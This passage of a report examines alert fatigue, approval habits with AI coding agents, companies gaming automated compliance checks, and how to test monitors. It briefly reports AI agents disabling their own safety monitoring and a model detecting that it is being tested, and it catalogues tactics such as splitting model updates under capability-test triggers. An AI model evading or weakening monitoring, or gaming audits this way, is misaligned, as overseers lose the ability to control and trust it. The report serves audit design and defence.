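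These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that repeats cause inattention. Inattention could also cause some of the repeats, because a reminder that a clinician declines may appear again at the next visit. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponed alerts fired again and that postponing them saved no time. It suggests a longer interval before an alert returns, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit.

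Experiments that removed alerts provide clearer evidence, though on a narrower question. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, a health system switched a filter for shingles vaccination alerts on and off over six weeks.

| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts clinicians acted on | 1,162 | 1,118 |
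| Vaccinations ordered | 331 | 326 |

The filter removed 42% of the alerts with no significant fall in orders, although six weeks is too short to rule out a small one. Clinicians acted on no more alerts than before, but the share they acted on rose from 19% to 32% because the filter removed alerts they were already ignoring. In the physicians' study, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. Cutting useless alerts therefore saves time with little harm, but there is no sign in either study that people then look harder at the rest.

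### Standing waivers in security rules

Security teams receive more alerts than hospitals do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% came from real attacks. Another 49% came from activity that matched the rule but had a legitimate business reason, such as a backup program copying files. Teams usually respond by adding an exclusion, so that the rule ignores the backup program from then on.

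Each exclusion may be sensible, but in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use, most exclusions stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to the collection and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule it weakened was the only one covering a particular kind of attack.

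In one rule, a maintainer excluded every program in a standard Windows folder and left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the exact programs they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer a plausible explanation. People review a rule when it raises an alert, so an exclusion suppresses the alerts that would prompt them to reconsider the exclusion. Nobody is responsible for removing an exclusion once someone has added it to stop unwanted alerts. The data come from a shared collection, and a company may manage its own copy better. But an AI developer that lets reviewers waive exceptions should expect the waivers to pile up unless it deliberately ends them.

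### Approving what AI agents do

Coding agents ask their users for permission many times a day, so they provide some of the best recent evidence on approval habits. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

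Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command, because approval rates alone don't show whether anyone reads the requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

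The decline with longer sessions looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some testers probably couldn't tell what the command did, or cared less because the project wasn't their own.

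Anthropic used the results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands and is now the default for many users. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, an automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but the trial gives little reason to expect such a review to be effective if the reviewer is clicking through a long series of requests.

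People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven actions.

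Yan's participants probably caught more than Anthropic's testers partly because Yan described each action in plain language, whereas a shell command can be hard to read. It probably also helped that more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, a much higher rate than in real use, which gave participants a reason to stay alert.

Another group in the same experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11. Yet these participants approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests, but the result is still good evidence that fewer interruptions don't automatically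 make decisions more careful.

Users' accounts fit these results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. For the same reason, an AI company should be wary of automating a decision just because reviewers always approve it.

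The information in the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

### A queue of 400 exceptions a day

Suppose a company's access checks raise 400 exceptions a day and its three reviewers can each handle 60. That leaves 220 unreviewed each day. After 20 working days the backlog is 4,400, which would take the whole team more than 24 days to clear even if no new exceptions arrived. If the manager orders the team to keep up, each reviewer has to close about 133 a day. In a seven-hour day, that cuts the time for each exception from seven minutes to just over three. The dashboard no longer shows a backlog, but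 the reviews are probably worse.

Suppose also that eight of the 400 are real violations, and that 240 come from a faulty tool that renews permissions without recording the approval number. Those 240 are spread evenly over 30 accounts, and the eight violations are among the other 160. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they look at, which is optimistic.

| Response | Daily work, in exceptions | Left over | Violations found, on average |
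|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 220 | 3.6 of 8 |
| Hire four more reviewers | 400 | 0 | 8 |
| Raise the threshold to leave 180 exceptions, including six violations | 180 | 0 | 6 |
| Group the 240 into 30 cases, each taking as long as two exceptions | 220 | 40 | 6.5 |
| Repair the tool | 160 | 0 | 8 |

Hiring more reviewers clears the queue, but 98% of the exceptions each one sees are still unimportant. Ancker and colleagues' findings suggest that this proportion matters more than total workload. Seven reviewers can handle only 420 exceptions, so the backlog returns as soon as one goes on holiday.

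Raising the threshold is quick and finds more violations than reviewing exceptions at random. However, the two violations below the threshold go unreviewed every day, and a company seldom knows in advance how many it will miss.

Grouping related exceptions, as Perols and Murthy proposed, has some support from security research. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts partly by what else had happened on the same computer, such as several different rules firing within a short time. Across eight datasets, the method ranked a random real alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity. One security centre had reported an 80% cut in alerts from a similar method. But Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on stored alerts, without human reviewers, so they didn't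 measure whether it reduces fatigue. Grouping also creates a risk that a reviewer will find one innocent explanation and close every exception in the case.

Repairing the tool is the best choice. It removes 60% of the exceptions, raises the share that are real from 2% to 5%, and restores the missing approval records. A waiver for the tool would remove the same 240 exceptions without restoring the records, so an unapproved renewal would look the same as an approved one. The repair works only because so many exceptions have one cause, which is a good reason to count exceptions by cause every week. While engineers fix the tool, the company can lend the team a reviewer or grant a short waiver.

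### Remedies and the evidence for them

Each check should have a named owner who answers for the claim it supports and has the authority to repair or retire it. The evidence for this comes mostly from experience. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, hospital staff gave opinions about their alerts, but none could offer evidence of how well the alerts worked. One complained of "Too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in." *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a team of clinicians and analysts at the Mayo Clinic that met every two weeks to find and correct faulty alerts. The owner's authority also needs limits. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when overrides of a hospital check exceed a ceiling, staff try a new threshold in the background and adopt it only after clinicians have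 reviewed it. This design is untested in live care, but it would stop an owner from quietly raising the threshold until the complaints ended.

Best and colleagues recommend keeping most measurements as metrics that the owner watches, and raising an alarm only when someone needs to act. For example, a dashboard can show the share of permissions renewed late, with an alarm when it passes 5%. In the tobacco study, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't, so moving an exception from an alarm to a dashboard will probably mean that fewer people act on it. A company should do this only with exceptions that can wait.

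*Alarms on trends.* One suggestion in the Australian study is to ignore a single exception and raise an alarm after more than three months of exceptions. This suits slow problems such as late training or overdue paperwork, but not an unapproved copy of model weights. Best and colleagues also raise the case of a control that steadily reaches 94% compliance against a target of 95%. Reviewers would soon ignore a permanent alarm, so the owner should either repair the control or openly accept 94%.

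*Waivers that expire.* Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend an expiry or review date for each exclusion, though they didn't test one. A waiver for the faulty tool might name its owner and reason, cover only that tool's renewals and end after 30 days. The check should keep counting the exceptions that the waiver hides, because a jump from 240 a day to 600 would be a reason to review the waiver early. Expiry dates also create work, since a company with 300 waivers of 90 days each has to reconsider more than three a day on average. People can renew a waiver by habit as easily as they approve a command. Requiring someone other than the original requester to renew each waiver may help.

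Moving reviewers between queues, or limiting how long they spend on one, is common sense, but none of these studies tested it. Refusals fell after 50 requests in Anthropic's trial, which modestly supports shorter sessions. But Ancker and colleagues found no decline as reminders aged. A reviewer who is new to a queue may also miss what an experienced one would recognise.

Reviewers may stay more attentive if they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people who click through small requests will push back on a larger one. A company can also reduce the number of requests by confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes do limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an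 Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, and notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

Training seems to help less. After the intensive-care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose only from 39% to 47%.

### Signs of fatigue and when they mislead

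The usual warning signs that reviewers are paying less attention are falling review times, approval rates close to 100%, exceptions closed in batches, identical written reasons and a growing number of waivers. These are easy to track, but each can have an innocent cause.

When almost every request is harmless, a careful reviewer and one who never reads anything will have nearly the same approval rate. Falling review times don't prove inattention either, because people also get faster with experience or when the screen shows the evidence more clearly. Comparing a reviewer's times on easy and hard cases is more informative. A reviewer who takes ten seconds over a routine renewal may be efficient, but one who also takes ten seconds over the first export of a new model's weights probably isn't reading.

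People may also supervise in ways that approval figures don't measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A company that tracked only approvals could conclude that its experienced staff had stopped paying attention.

An empty queue can also be misleading, because reviewers can close exceptions without investigating them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. In the example of 400 exceptions, the rate is 55%, but a reviewer could bring it to zero in a minute by selecting all the open exceptions and clicking "close".

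A second reviewer can re-examine a sample of closed exceptions each week without seeing the first decision. The sample should favour high-risk cases. If the two reviewers often disagree, the manager should ask the first one why before blaming fatigue, because the instructions may be unclear. When violations are too rare for the sample to show whether reviewers miss them, the company can plant harmless test violations and count how many its reviewers catch.

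## Preventing companies from gaming automated checks

*Gaming* a check means satisfying it without achieving the obligation's purpose. A company that knows a check's exact rule can often avoid raising any exceptions, and even attentive reviewers can investigate only the exceptions that reach them.

Suppose a company requires a director's approval for purchases above $10,000, and a manager wants an $18,000 server without waiting for approval. The manager places two $9,000 orders with the same supplier. A script that compares each order with the limit passes both because each is below it. A director who saw the two invoices together would probably ask about them.

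An AI developer can do the same with a model. Suppose its policy requires a full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever a new version scores more than 10% higher than the previous one on a standard benchmark. The developer releases three updates, each scoring 8% higher than the one before. None triggers the tests, but the third scores 26% higher than the last fully tested version. This can happen without anyone planning it, since engineers often release small improvements.

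Adding up the parts fixes the problem in both cases. The script can total each buyer's orders from one supplier over 30 days. It can also compare each new version with the last fully tested one, which would trigger the tests at the second update.

Any precise rule is narrower than its purpose, so people who know the rule can look for the least they can do to pass. Automation makes this easier in one respect, because software applies the rule the same way every time and whatever passed last month will pass again. The table lists five common forms of gaming.

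| Form | In a company's accounts | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Repaying a loan just before the year-end accounts and borrowing again in January | Running the strictest misuse filter only during the week of an audit |
| Choice of definition | Counting a sale when the order arrives rather than when the customer pays | Counting an answer as harmful only if it contains complete instructions |
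| Narrowing the population | Leaving a loss-making subsidiary out of the figures | Reporting the filter's error rate for English only |
| Staying just inside a limit | Splitting a purchase | Stopping a training run just below the number of operations that triggers a legal duty |
| Producing the document without the work | Signing for a stock count that nobody carried out | Copying the last model's risk assessment and changing the name |

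Some ways of gaming a check are hard to distinguish from honest choices. A company may have a good reason to prefer one definition of a harmful answer. But if it chooses whichever of five definitions makes its results look best each quarter, it is gaming the check, even though it could defend each report.

### Experiments on people under continuous monitoring

*Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) described the most direct experiment on how managers react to continuous monitoring, but nobody should rely on it. The paper reported randomly assigning 72 experienced corporate managers to periodic or continuous monitoring, and to short-term or long-term incentives.

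They reported that, among managers with short-term incentives, those under continuous monitoring were less inclined to manipulate earnings through business decisions, such as postponing necessary spending to raise this quarter's profit. However, monitored managers were also less willing to continue with a risky but viable project, especially if their incentives were short-term. Monitored managers with long-term incentives were less willing to change how much they invested in the project, even though more investment would have made success more likely.

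The journal retracted the paper in 2015, after an investigation by Bentley University, Hunton's former employer, found that Hunton had fabricated data in two papers. Bentley's provost told staff that Hunton had acted alone (*Statement from Provost Michael J. Page*). *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (Retraction Watch, 2015) reports that the American Accounting Association then withdrew 25 more papers because Hunton's coauthors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. The association found no evidence that the coauthors knew of the misconduct. A 2010 follow-up on continuous monitoring has also been retracted, according to Retraction Watch.

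Continuous monitoring may still have harmful effects despite the retraction. A team whose filter is checked daily could plausibly avoid trying a better one that might do worse in its first week. But the 2008 paper is not evidence for that or for the useful effect, and anyone who finds it in an older review of continuous auditing should disregard it.

In *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, Gonzalez (2012) gave participants repeated chances to commit fraud under continuous or periodic auditing. Compared with periodic auditing, continuous auditing reduced participants' sense that they had an opportunity to commit fraud more when the audit was likely to catch it, but less when the audit was unlikely to. These perceptions had no measurable effect on how often participants committed fraud, perhaps because the instructions avoided words such as "fraud",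 which made cheating easier to excuse.

A later experiment, reported in *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent* (Gonzalez and Hoffman, 2018), did find an effect on behaviour. According to the summary in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* (Barr-Pulliam, 2019), prompt alerts improved compliance overall, but managers also learned from them where the monitoring was weak, and fraud increased in those areas. A manager who breaks a rule ten times without hearing anything can guess that the software doesn't check it, which would take months to learn under an annual audit. A company should therefore think carefully about who sees the exceptions its software flags, and how soon. An engineer needs a prompt alert to repair a fault, but doesn't need a list of everything the software tests.

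Internal auditors expect continuous auditing to discourage manipulation. Barr-Pulliam asked 188 of them to predict what a manager in an invented case would do, and they thought manipulation least likely when auditing was continuous and the audit department kept its advisory work separate. The study did not measure how managers actually behave.

In *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees' Likelihood of Complying*, Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla (2024) asked 125 sales professionals what discount they would give a customer when company policy allowed at most 50%. Continuous auditing had no significant overall effect on the discounts they offered. Less conscientious participants facing a business crisis seemed more likely to exceed the limit under continuous auditing, but that result could easily be chance because the 125 people were split into four groups and then by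 personality. It would be unwise to assume that people will follow the rules just because software is checking them.

### What happened to automated pollution monitors

Better evidence comes from air pollution, where officials have strong reasons to report good figures and satellites measure the same air independently.

Automating pollution monitoring at first made the reported figures more accurate. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Greenstone, He and colleagues, found that when Chinese cities replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors, reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Most likely, officials had been understating pollution and could no longer edit the numbers.

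Officials could still change the air that reached the sensor. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe a common tactic of spraying water near the monitors to lower their readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. No check on the data alone would have exposed this, because the monitors accurately recorded the air they received.

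In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow close to local officials. But the cities could still hire the same firms for other work. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The rise came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

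After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites showed no change. Officials also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform in those cities. The exact share is uncertain because satellite measurements are less precise than ground stations and cities chose when to sign contracts, but the gap between station and satellite readings is still hard to explain without misconduct.

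The same problem could arise with AI developers' external auditors. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but a rule that covers only the audit fee would have allowed everything the Chinese cities did. The rule also needs to cover consulting, software sales and contracts signed soon after the audit ends. This could shrink the pool of auditors, because few organisations can evaluate advanced models and some may prefer the other work.

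Under the US Clean Air Act, some sites measure the air once every six days, on a published schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which led Zou to suggest that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

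The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency found a similar pattern in a 2025 report. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot levels were about 9% higher on days when sites that measure every third day were not measuring. The inspector general found no proof of bad intent at any particular site, but recommended limiting who receives the measurement schedule.

Some pollution monitors may also stop sampling when high pollution is forecast. Mu, Rubin and Zou compared gaps in monitoring data with days on which local governments had forecast high pollution, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

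An auditor can apply this test directly to an AI company's logs. If the misuse filter's log is missing for 1% of ordinary hours but 6% of hours when users were attacking the service, someone should find out why. The cause may be innocent, such as heavy traffic overloading the logging server, but it would still need to be fixed.

### Burnat and Davidson's benchmark

Field studies can show that gaming happens, but they seldom let researchers compare several defences against the same behaviour. Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a simulation to make this comparison in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*.

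A simulated company reports one rate in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. The rate might be the share of harmful posts that the company removed within a day, so a higher rate looks better. The true rate starts at 0.5 in the main version and drifts slightly at random from round to round. The auditor commits to a policy for choosing which rounds to audit. The company then commits to a reporting strategy, knowing the policy. Neither can change its plan later, though a plan can depend on what happens.

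Burnat and Davidson gave the company five strategies:

- *Delay* reports the rate from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift* adds five percentage points to the true rate every time.
- *Cherry-pick* calculates five estimates of the rate, as if from five defensible definitions, and reports the highest.
- *Attrition* adds five points and cuts the number of records behind the report from 1,000 to 100 whenever the true rate is below 0.40.
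- *OffAuditDrift* reports honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check and adds five points in the others.

The auditor has five policies. *One-shot* audits a single round, and *Periodic* audits every third round. *Scheduled-random* audits four rounds chosen at random, but in the main experiment the company sees the chosen dates. *Min-sample floor* uses the same schedule as Periodic and also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 records. Under *Suspicion-escalation*, the auditor plans only two audits but audits every later round after finding a gap of more than four points.

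In an audited round, the auditor learns the true rate m and compares it with the reported rate r, which the company based on n records. The auditor flags the report if

|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The right-hand side is the acceptance band, which allows for the chance error in an honest sample. About 95% of honest reports fall within it.

The company can game this check because it chooses n, the number of records. Suppose the true rate is 45% and the company reports 50%. With 1,000 records, the band is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031, so the auditor accepts a difference of up to 3.1 points and flags this five-point overstatement. With 100 records, the band is about 0.098, and the same overstatement passes. At a reported rate of 50%, it passes with any sample of 384 records or fewer.

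The next table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, that passed before the auditor first flagged a report. A run in which the auditor flagged no reports counts as 12 rounds. For Attrition, the true rate started at 0.30 so that the company shrank its sample in every round.

| Strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled-random, dates disclosed | Min-sample floor | Suspicion-escalation |
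|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| OffAuditDrift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Every audit policy caught Drift, the crudest gaming strategy. Suspicion-escalation took longer than Periodic to catch it but then audited every remaining round, which halved the amount of misreporting in unaudited rounds. Under Periodic, a Bonferroni correction for the number of audits increased the time to detect Cherry-pick from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

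More frequent auditing did not help against Attrition. Suspicion-escalation detected the five-point gap and increased its audits to eight rounds, but each report still fell within the wide band. Burnat and Davidson prove that, for overstatements of this size, even auditing all 12 rounds with this rule would fail.

The minimum sample size worked, but it would also flag an honest company with few records. A chatbot may have only 300 relevant conversations a quarter in Estonian, and the company can't make people use it more. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at how the sample size changes over time. A service that has always had 300 records is less suspicious than one whose count falls from 1,000 to 100 just as its results get worse.

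Another option, which none of the five policies uses, is to combine rounds. Errors from honest sampling go in both directions and tend to cancel out, while Attrition always adds five points. Four audits of 100 records each give 400 records. At a rate of 0.5, the band for that many records is 0.049, just narrow enough to expose the overstatement. The Estonian service could keep submitting small samples without being flagged every time.

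OffAuditDrift defeated all five policies because the company knew the audit dates, so Burnat and Davidson reran the random policy with the dates kept private. They tested a company that added five points every time and one that guessed the dates and reported honestly on the dates it guessed. Both were caught in all 30 runs, the first after an average of 1.3 rounds and the second after 2.1.

The 1.3 rounds matches the figure for Drift under disclosed random dates, so secrecy didn't catch a company that ignores the timetable any faster. It helped by stopping a company that would otherwise use the timetable to escape. Chance also made the figure slightly low, since the expected wait for the first of four random audits in 12 rounds is 1.6 rounds.

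Secret audit dates work much less well against rare misreporting. If four of 12 rounds are audited at random, a company that overstates its rate in only one round has a two-thirds chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to about 25% if it overstates its rate in three rounds, and to 3% if it does so in six. Auditing a random third of the rounds is therefore not enough when a single false report could do serious harm.

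The data are synthetic, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real companies use these strategies. Burnat and Davidson chose values that would make the strategies work, including the tenfold drop in sample size. They also assumed that the auditor learns the true rate exactly, which is rarely possible with AI behaviour, and they left out the fines and profits needed to predict which strategy a company would prefer. The results are useful for finding weaknesses in an audit policy before a company does.

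### Comparing the remedies

*Evidence that the company does not control* should come first, because the other remedies achieve little without it. For example, a surprise audit of a log is unreliable if the release team could have edited the log beforehand. For records, the evidence can come from the independent counts and receipts already described. For a model's behaviour, an auditor can open ordinary customer accounts and send test requests through them, so that the company can't easily give the auditor a safer version than its customers get. This works only while the accounts look ordinary, and it can't test models that a company uses only internally.

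*Fixed definitions* are the simplest remedy. In the benchmark, choosing the best of five estimates raised the reported rate by about 4.5 points, nearly as much as Drift's invented five points. A single agreed definition would remove that choice. Clear rules may also deter people directly. In an experiment with three invented cases, *Evidence of Auditing as a Deterrent to Financial Reporting Irregularities* found that auditing was a strong deterrent when the violation was unambiguous, the sum was material and the incentive to misstate income was low. This finding may not apply to a developer about to release a flagship model, which has a very strong incentive to misreport.

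Definitions sometimes have to change, for example when users find a new kind of harmful request. The company should then report the rate under both the old and new definitions for a few periods, so that the auditor can see how much of any improvement came from the new wording. The definition should also state which cases the rate covers. For example, "the error rate for all languages with at least 100 conversations" gives the company less freedom to choose which data to count than "the error rate" does.

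Auditing at secret, random times helps only when the auditor can't check everything. If software compares every permission with an approval each night, hiding its schedule gains nothing because no day goes unaudited. Secrecy is more useful for expensive checks, such as interviewing staff, trying to retrieve old logs or having specialists attack a filter. It can't stop a company from consistently using a flattering definition.

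*Rotating checks* makes it harder for companies to learn weak spots like those the managers exploited in Gonzalez and Hoffman's paper. The definition stays the same while the auditor changes the test. To check that staff review flagged conversations, the auditor might reread closed cases one month, plant test cases the next and interview reviewers the month after. Rotating test questions also makes it harder to train a model to pass them, though the model may still detect that it is being tested. But results from different tests are hard to compare, so it makes sense to keep a fixed core for tracking trends and rotate the rest.

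*Human review of purpose* is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses documents produced without the work. Software can detect that a risk assessment is 98% identical to the last one, but a person has to decide whether the two models were similar enough to explain that or whether nobody did the assessment. The reviewer should read a few complete cases and ask what the obligation was meant to prevent and whether the company's actions could have prevented it. Someone asking that about the three 8% updates would notice the missing tests even without a rule about cumulative change.

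Human review works best on a small number of cases, because people are slow and inconsistent. Some cases should be chosen at random and others because they are close to a limit. If the limit is $10,000 and a company places 40 orders between $9,500 and $10,000 but only three between $10,000 and $10,500, the reviewer should start with the 40. Modest evidence also suggests that personal contact deters misconduct. Barr-Pulliam describes an experiment by Gonzalez and Hoffman in which managers committed the least fraud when a computer found the discrepancy and a person told them about it face to face.

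### Whether secret criteria are unfair

A company might object that it can't comply with criteria it isn't allowed to see, which is a good objection to secret standards. If a regulator fined a developer because its filter missed more than 2% of harmful requests, but had never published the 2% limit, the developer couldn't have known how much to spend on the filter. An official could also invent the limit afterwards to punish a company that had annoyed the government.

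That objection is much weaker against secret audit dates. Burnat and Davidson separate how an auditor chooses the rounds from what the auditor discloses, so the policy can be public while the draw stays private. The company then knows the standard, the number of audits and the penalty for failing, but not the dates. Drivers accept the same arrangement when they know the speed limit but not where the police will be. A company that means to comply in every round loses little by not knowing which ones the auditor will check. An unannounced visit may still take engineers away from urgent work, so the policy can let the company postpone it by a day or two for a stated reason.

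The company also needs protection from an auditor who claims to choose dates at random but picks them to cause trouble. The auditor can publish a fingerprint of the schedule at the start and the schedule itself at the end, so that anyone can confirm that it didn't change. The auditor has to add a long random number to the schedule before computing the fingerprint, because there are only 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12 and the company could otherwise fingerprint each one and find the match. An independent body can make the draw so that others can trust that the original choice was random.

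Test questions are a harder case because they have to stay secret but also determine whether a company passes. A fair compromise is to publish the standard, the kinds of harm covered and some sample questions, and keep the remaining questions private until after the test. A company that fails should be able to see the questions it failed and dispute the grading, even though the auditor will then have to replace those questions. Secret indicators, such as a formula for spotting split purchases, can be fair if they are used only to select cases for a person to examine. Any penalty should still depend on a rule the company could have read beforehand.

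## Testing whether the monitoring itself works

A broken monitor can show the same dashboard as a working monitor at a company that breaks no rules. If the nightly comparison of permissions and approvals reports nothing for six months, every permission may have had an approval, or the script may have been reading an empty file. The company can write a second script to check the first, but that one can fail too. This is the regress problem, in which every automated check seems to need another check.

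Monitors can also fail because something interferes with them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents that write and repair a company's software may also have permission to change its monitoring software, so the company has to protect its monitors as well as test them.

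### Where the chain of checks can stop

Whether checks use different evidence matters more than how many checks there are. Suppose a script and a second check each miss one violation in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only one violation in 100 gets past both. But if their misses come from gaps in a log they both read, they miss the same violations, and one in ten still gets through. Adding a third check of that log would not help.

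Checking can therefore reasonably stop at independent evidence. If a gateway run by another team counts as many requests as the monitor examined, the monitor could have missed requests only if the gateway, which is not connected to it, had lost the same records.

Human tests can also end the chain, because a person can test the monitor without trusting its code, by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing whether an alarm goes off. Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. That decision should go to somebody who loses nothing by reporting a bad score, because the team that built the monitor has a reason to accept a mediocre one.

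Testing can't remove all doubt about whether a monitor works. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for the leading AI developers, and concede that even the strictest version couldn't give an absolute guarantee. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the monitor protects. A company can accept more doubt about a check on overdue training certificates than about a check on model weights.

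### Planting known violations

To test the check on access to weights, a tester might give an account access without approval, or use an unapproved account to read a dummy file that the storage system labels as weights. The tester should go through the same systems as a real offender, because typing a false entry into the monitor's input tests only the rule. Reading the dummy file also tests whether the storage system logs the event and whether the log reaches the monitor.

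Before starting, the tester gives a sealed list of the planted cases to someone outside the monitoring team. The company can then check the list if a real thief claims to have been part of the test, and can intervene if reviewers begin locking accounts that people need. The monitor's operators shouldn't know the test dates.

Suppose the company plants 50 violations and the monitor flags 42, or 84%. Another 50 might have given a somewhat different result. A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a range for the true detection rate:

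(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted violations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.84 and n = 50, the range is about 71% to 92%. Catching 420 of 500 would narrow it to between 81% and 87%. Catching all 50 would show only that the rate is probably above 93%, and the company would need to catch about 380 planted violations without a miss to show that it is probably above 99%.

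These figures hold only for the kinds of violation that the tester planted. The 50 might break down like this:

| Kind of violation | Planted | Flagged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without a valid approval | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Copying the file in small pieces over several weeks | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |

If the tester had planted 25 of each kind, the same monitor would have scored about 68%. A thief who knows about the access check would probably copy the weights slowly, so the 40% detection rate for slow copying matters more than the overall 84%, but ten cases are too few to estimate it well. The test gives no estimate for kinds of theft that nobody planted, such as carrying out a backup disk. Planted violations may also be easier to catch than real ones because testers seldom work as hard as thieves to hide what they do.

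The company should also count how many of the 42 flagged cases its reviewers recognised as violations. If they closed 12 as harmless, the whole process caught 30 out of 50, or 60%. Improving the script would not prevent those 12 misses, because the script had already flagged them.

### Looking for violations that nobody planted

Reading events that the monitor passed can reveal violations that the tester didn't think of, but a random sample finds only fairly common ones. If a sample of 300 events contains no violations, there could still be about 10,000 in a million events. It makes sense to draw part of the sample at random and the rest from the events that could do most harm, such as exports of complete models. When the reviewer finds a violation, the tester should add similar ones to the next set of planted violations.

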